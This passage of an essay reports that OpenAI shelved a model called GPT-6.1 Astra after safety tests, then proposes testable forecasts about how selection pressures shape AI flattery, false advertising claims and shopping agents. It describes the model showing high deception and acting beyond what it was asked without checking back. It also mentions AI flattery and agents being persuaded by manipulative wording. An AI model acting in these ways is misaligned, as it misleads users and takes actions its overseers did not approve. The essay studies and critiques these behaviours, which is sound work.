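
### A model that never went on sale

In September 2026, OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that the company had planned to launch the model in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially in handling tasks without human help.

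Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave two reasons for shelving the model (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception, and it was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. In 2025, good ratings had outweighed testers' doubts, but this time poor results on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, outweighed an expected gain in ability. We would expect this decision if OpenAI had kept its promise to treat deception as a reason to block a release.

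OpenAI may not have given up profit for safety. Customers don't want an agent that lies to them or acts without permission, so the model might have failed in the market too. OpenAI also still had a strong product to sell, having launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month. On its launch page, OpenAI calls Astra the smartest and most aligned model in the world, so it evidently thinks alignment attracts customers. But customers can't easily check that claim. Hendrycks warns that an AI can spread by appearing useful as well as by being useful, and appearing safe can help it spread in the same way.

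Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. Who sets the standard matters for forecasting as well as policy, because a company can relax its own standard when a rival gets ahead, but no developer gains an advantage by relaxing a standard that binds them all.

### Forecasts that could fail

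Alchian's weak version predicts that when the selection criterion changes, models that do better by the new criterion will become more common. If some large developers start refusing to release any model that fails a flattery test, while others continue to rely on user ratings, flattery should fall in the first group's models relative to the second's.

To check the forecast, researchers could test both groups' models before and after the change, on questions that no developer has seen. The forecast is wrong if the difference between the groups hasn't changed after a number of releases that the forecaster must set in advance, say three from each developer. It is also wrong if flattery drops on the developers' own tests but not on the hidden questions.

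A second forecast is that if regulators start fining companies for false claims in AI-written advertisements, false claims that a buyer can check, such as that a product is made of silicone, should become rarer. Vague praise such as "high-quality materials" should not, and it may spread as a substitute. The forecast is wrong if checkable false claims decline no faster than in similar markets without the fines.

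The criterion will also change if people let AI agents shop for them. As El and Zou point out, sellers would then gain by persuading the agents instead of their owners. A shopping agent might check every pitch against the product's specifications, which would make false claims less profitable, or it might be persuaded by wording that no person would find convincing. The weak version doesn't predict which will happen, only that pitches will get better at persuading agents. Researchers could test this by showing the same agents pitches written before and after people began using shopping agents, for identical products at identical prices. The prediction is wrong if the agents don't prefer the newer pitches.
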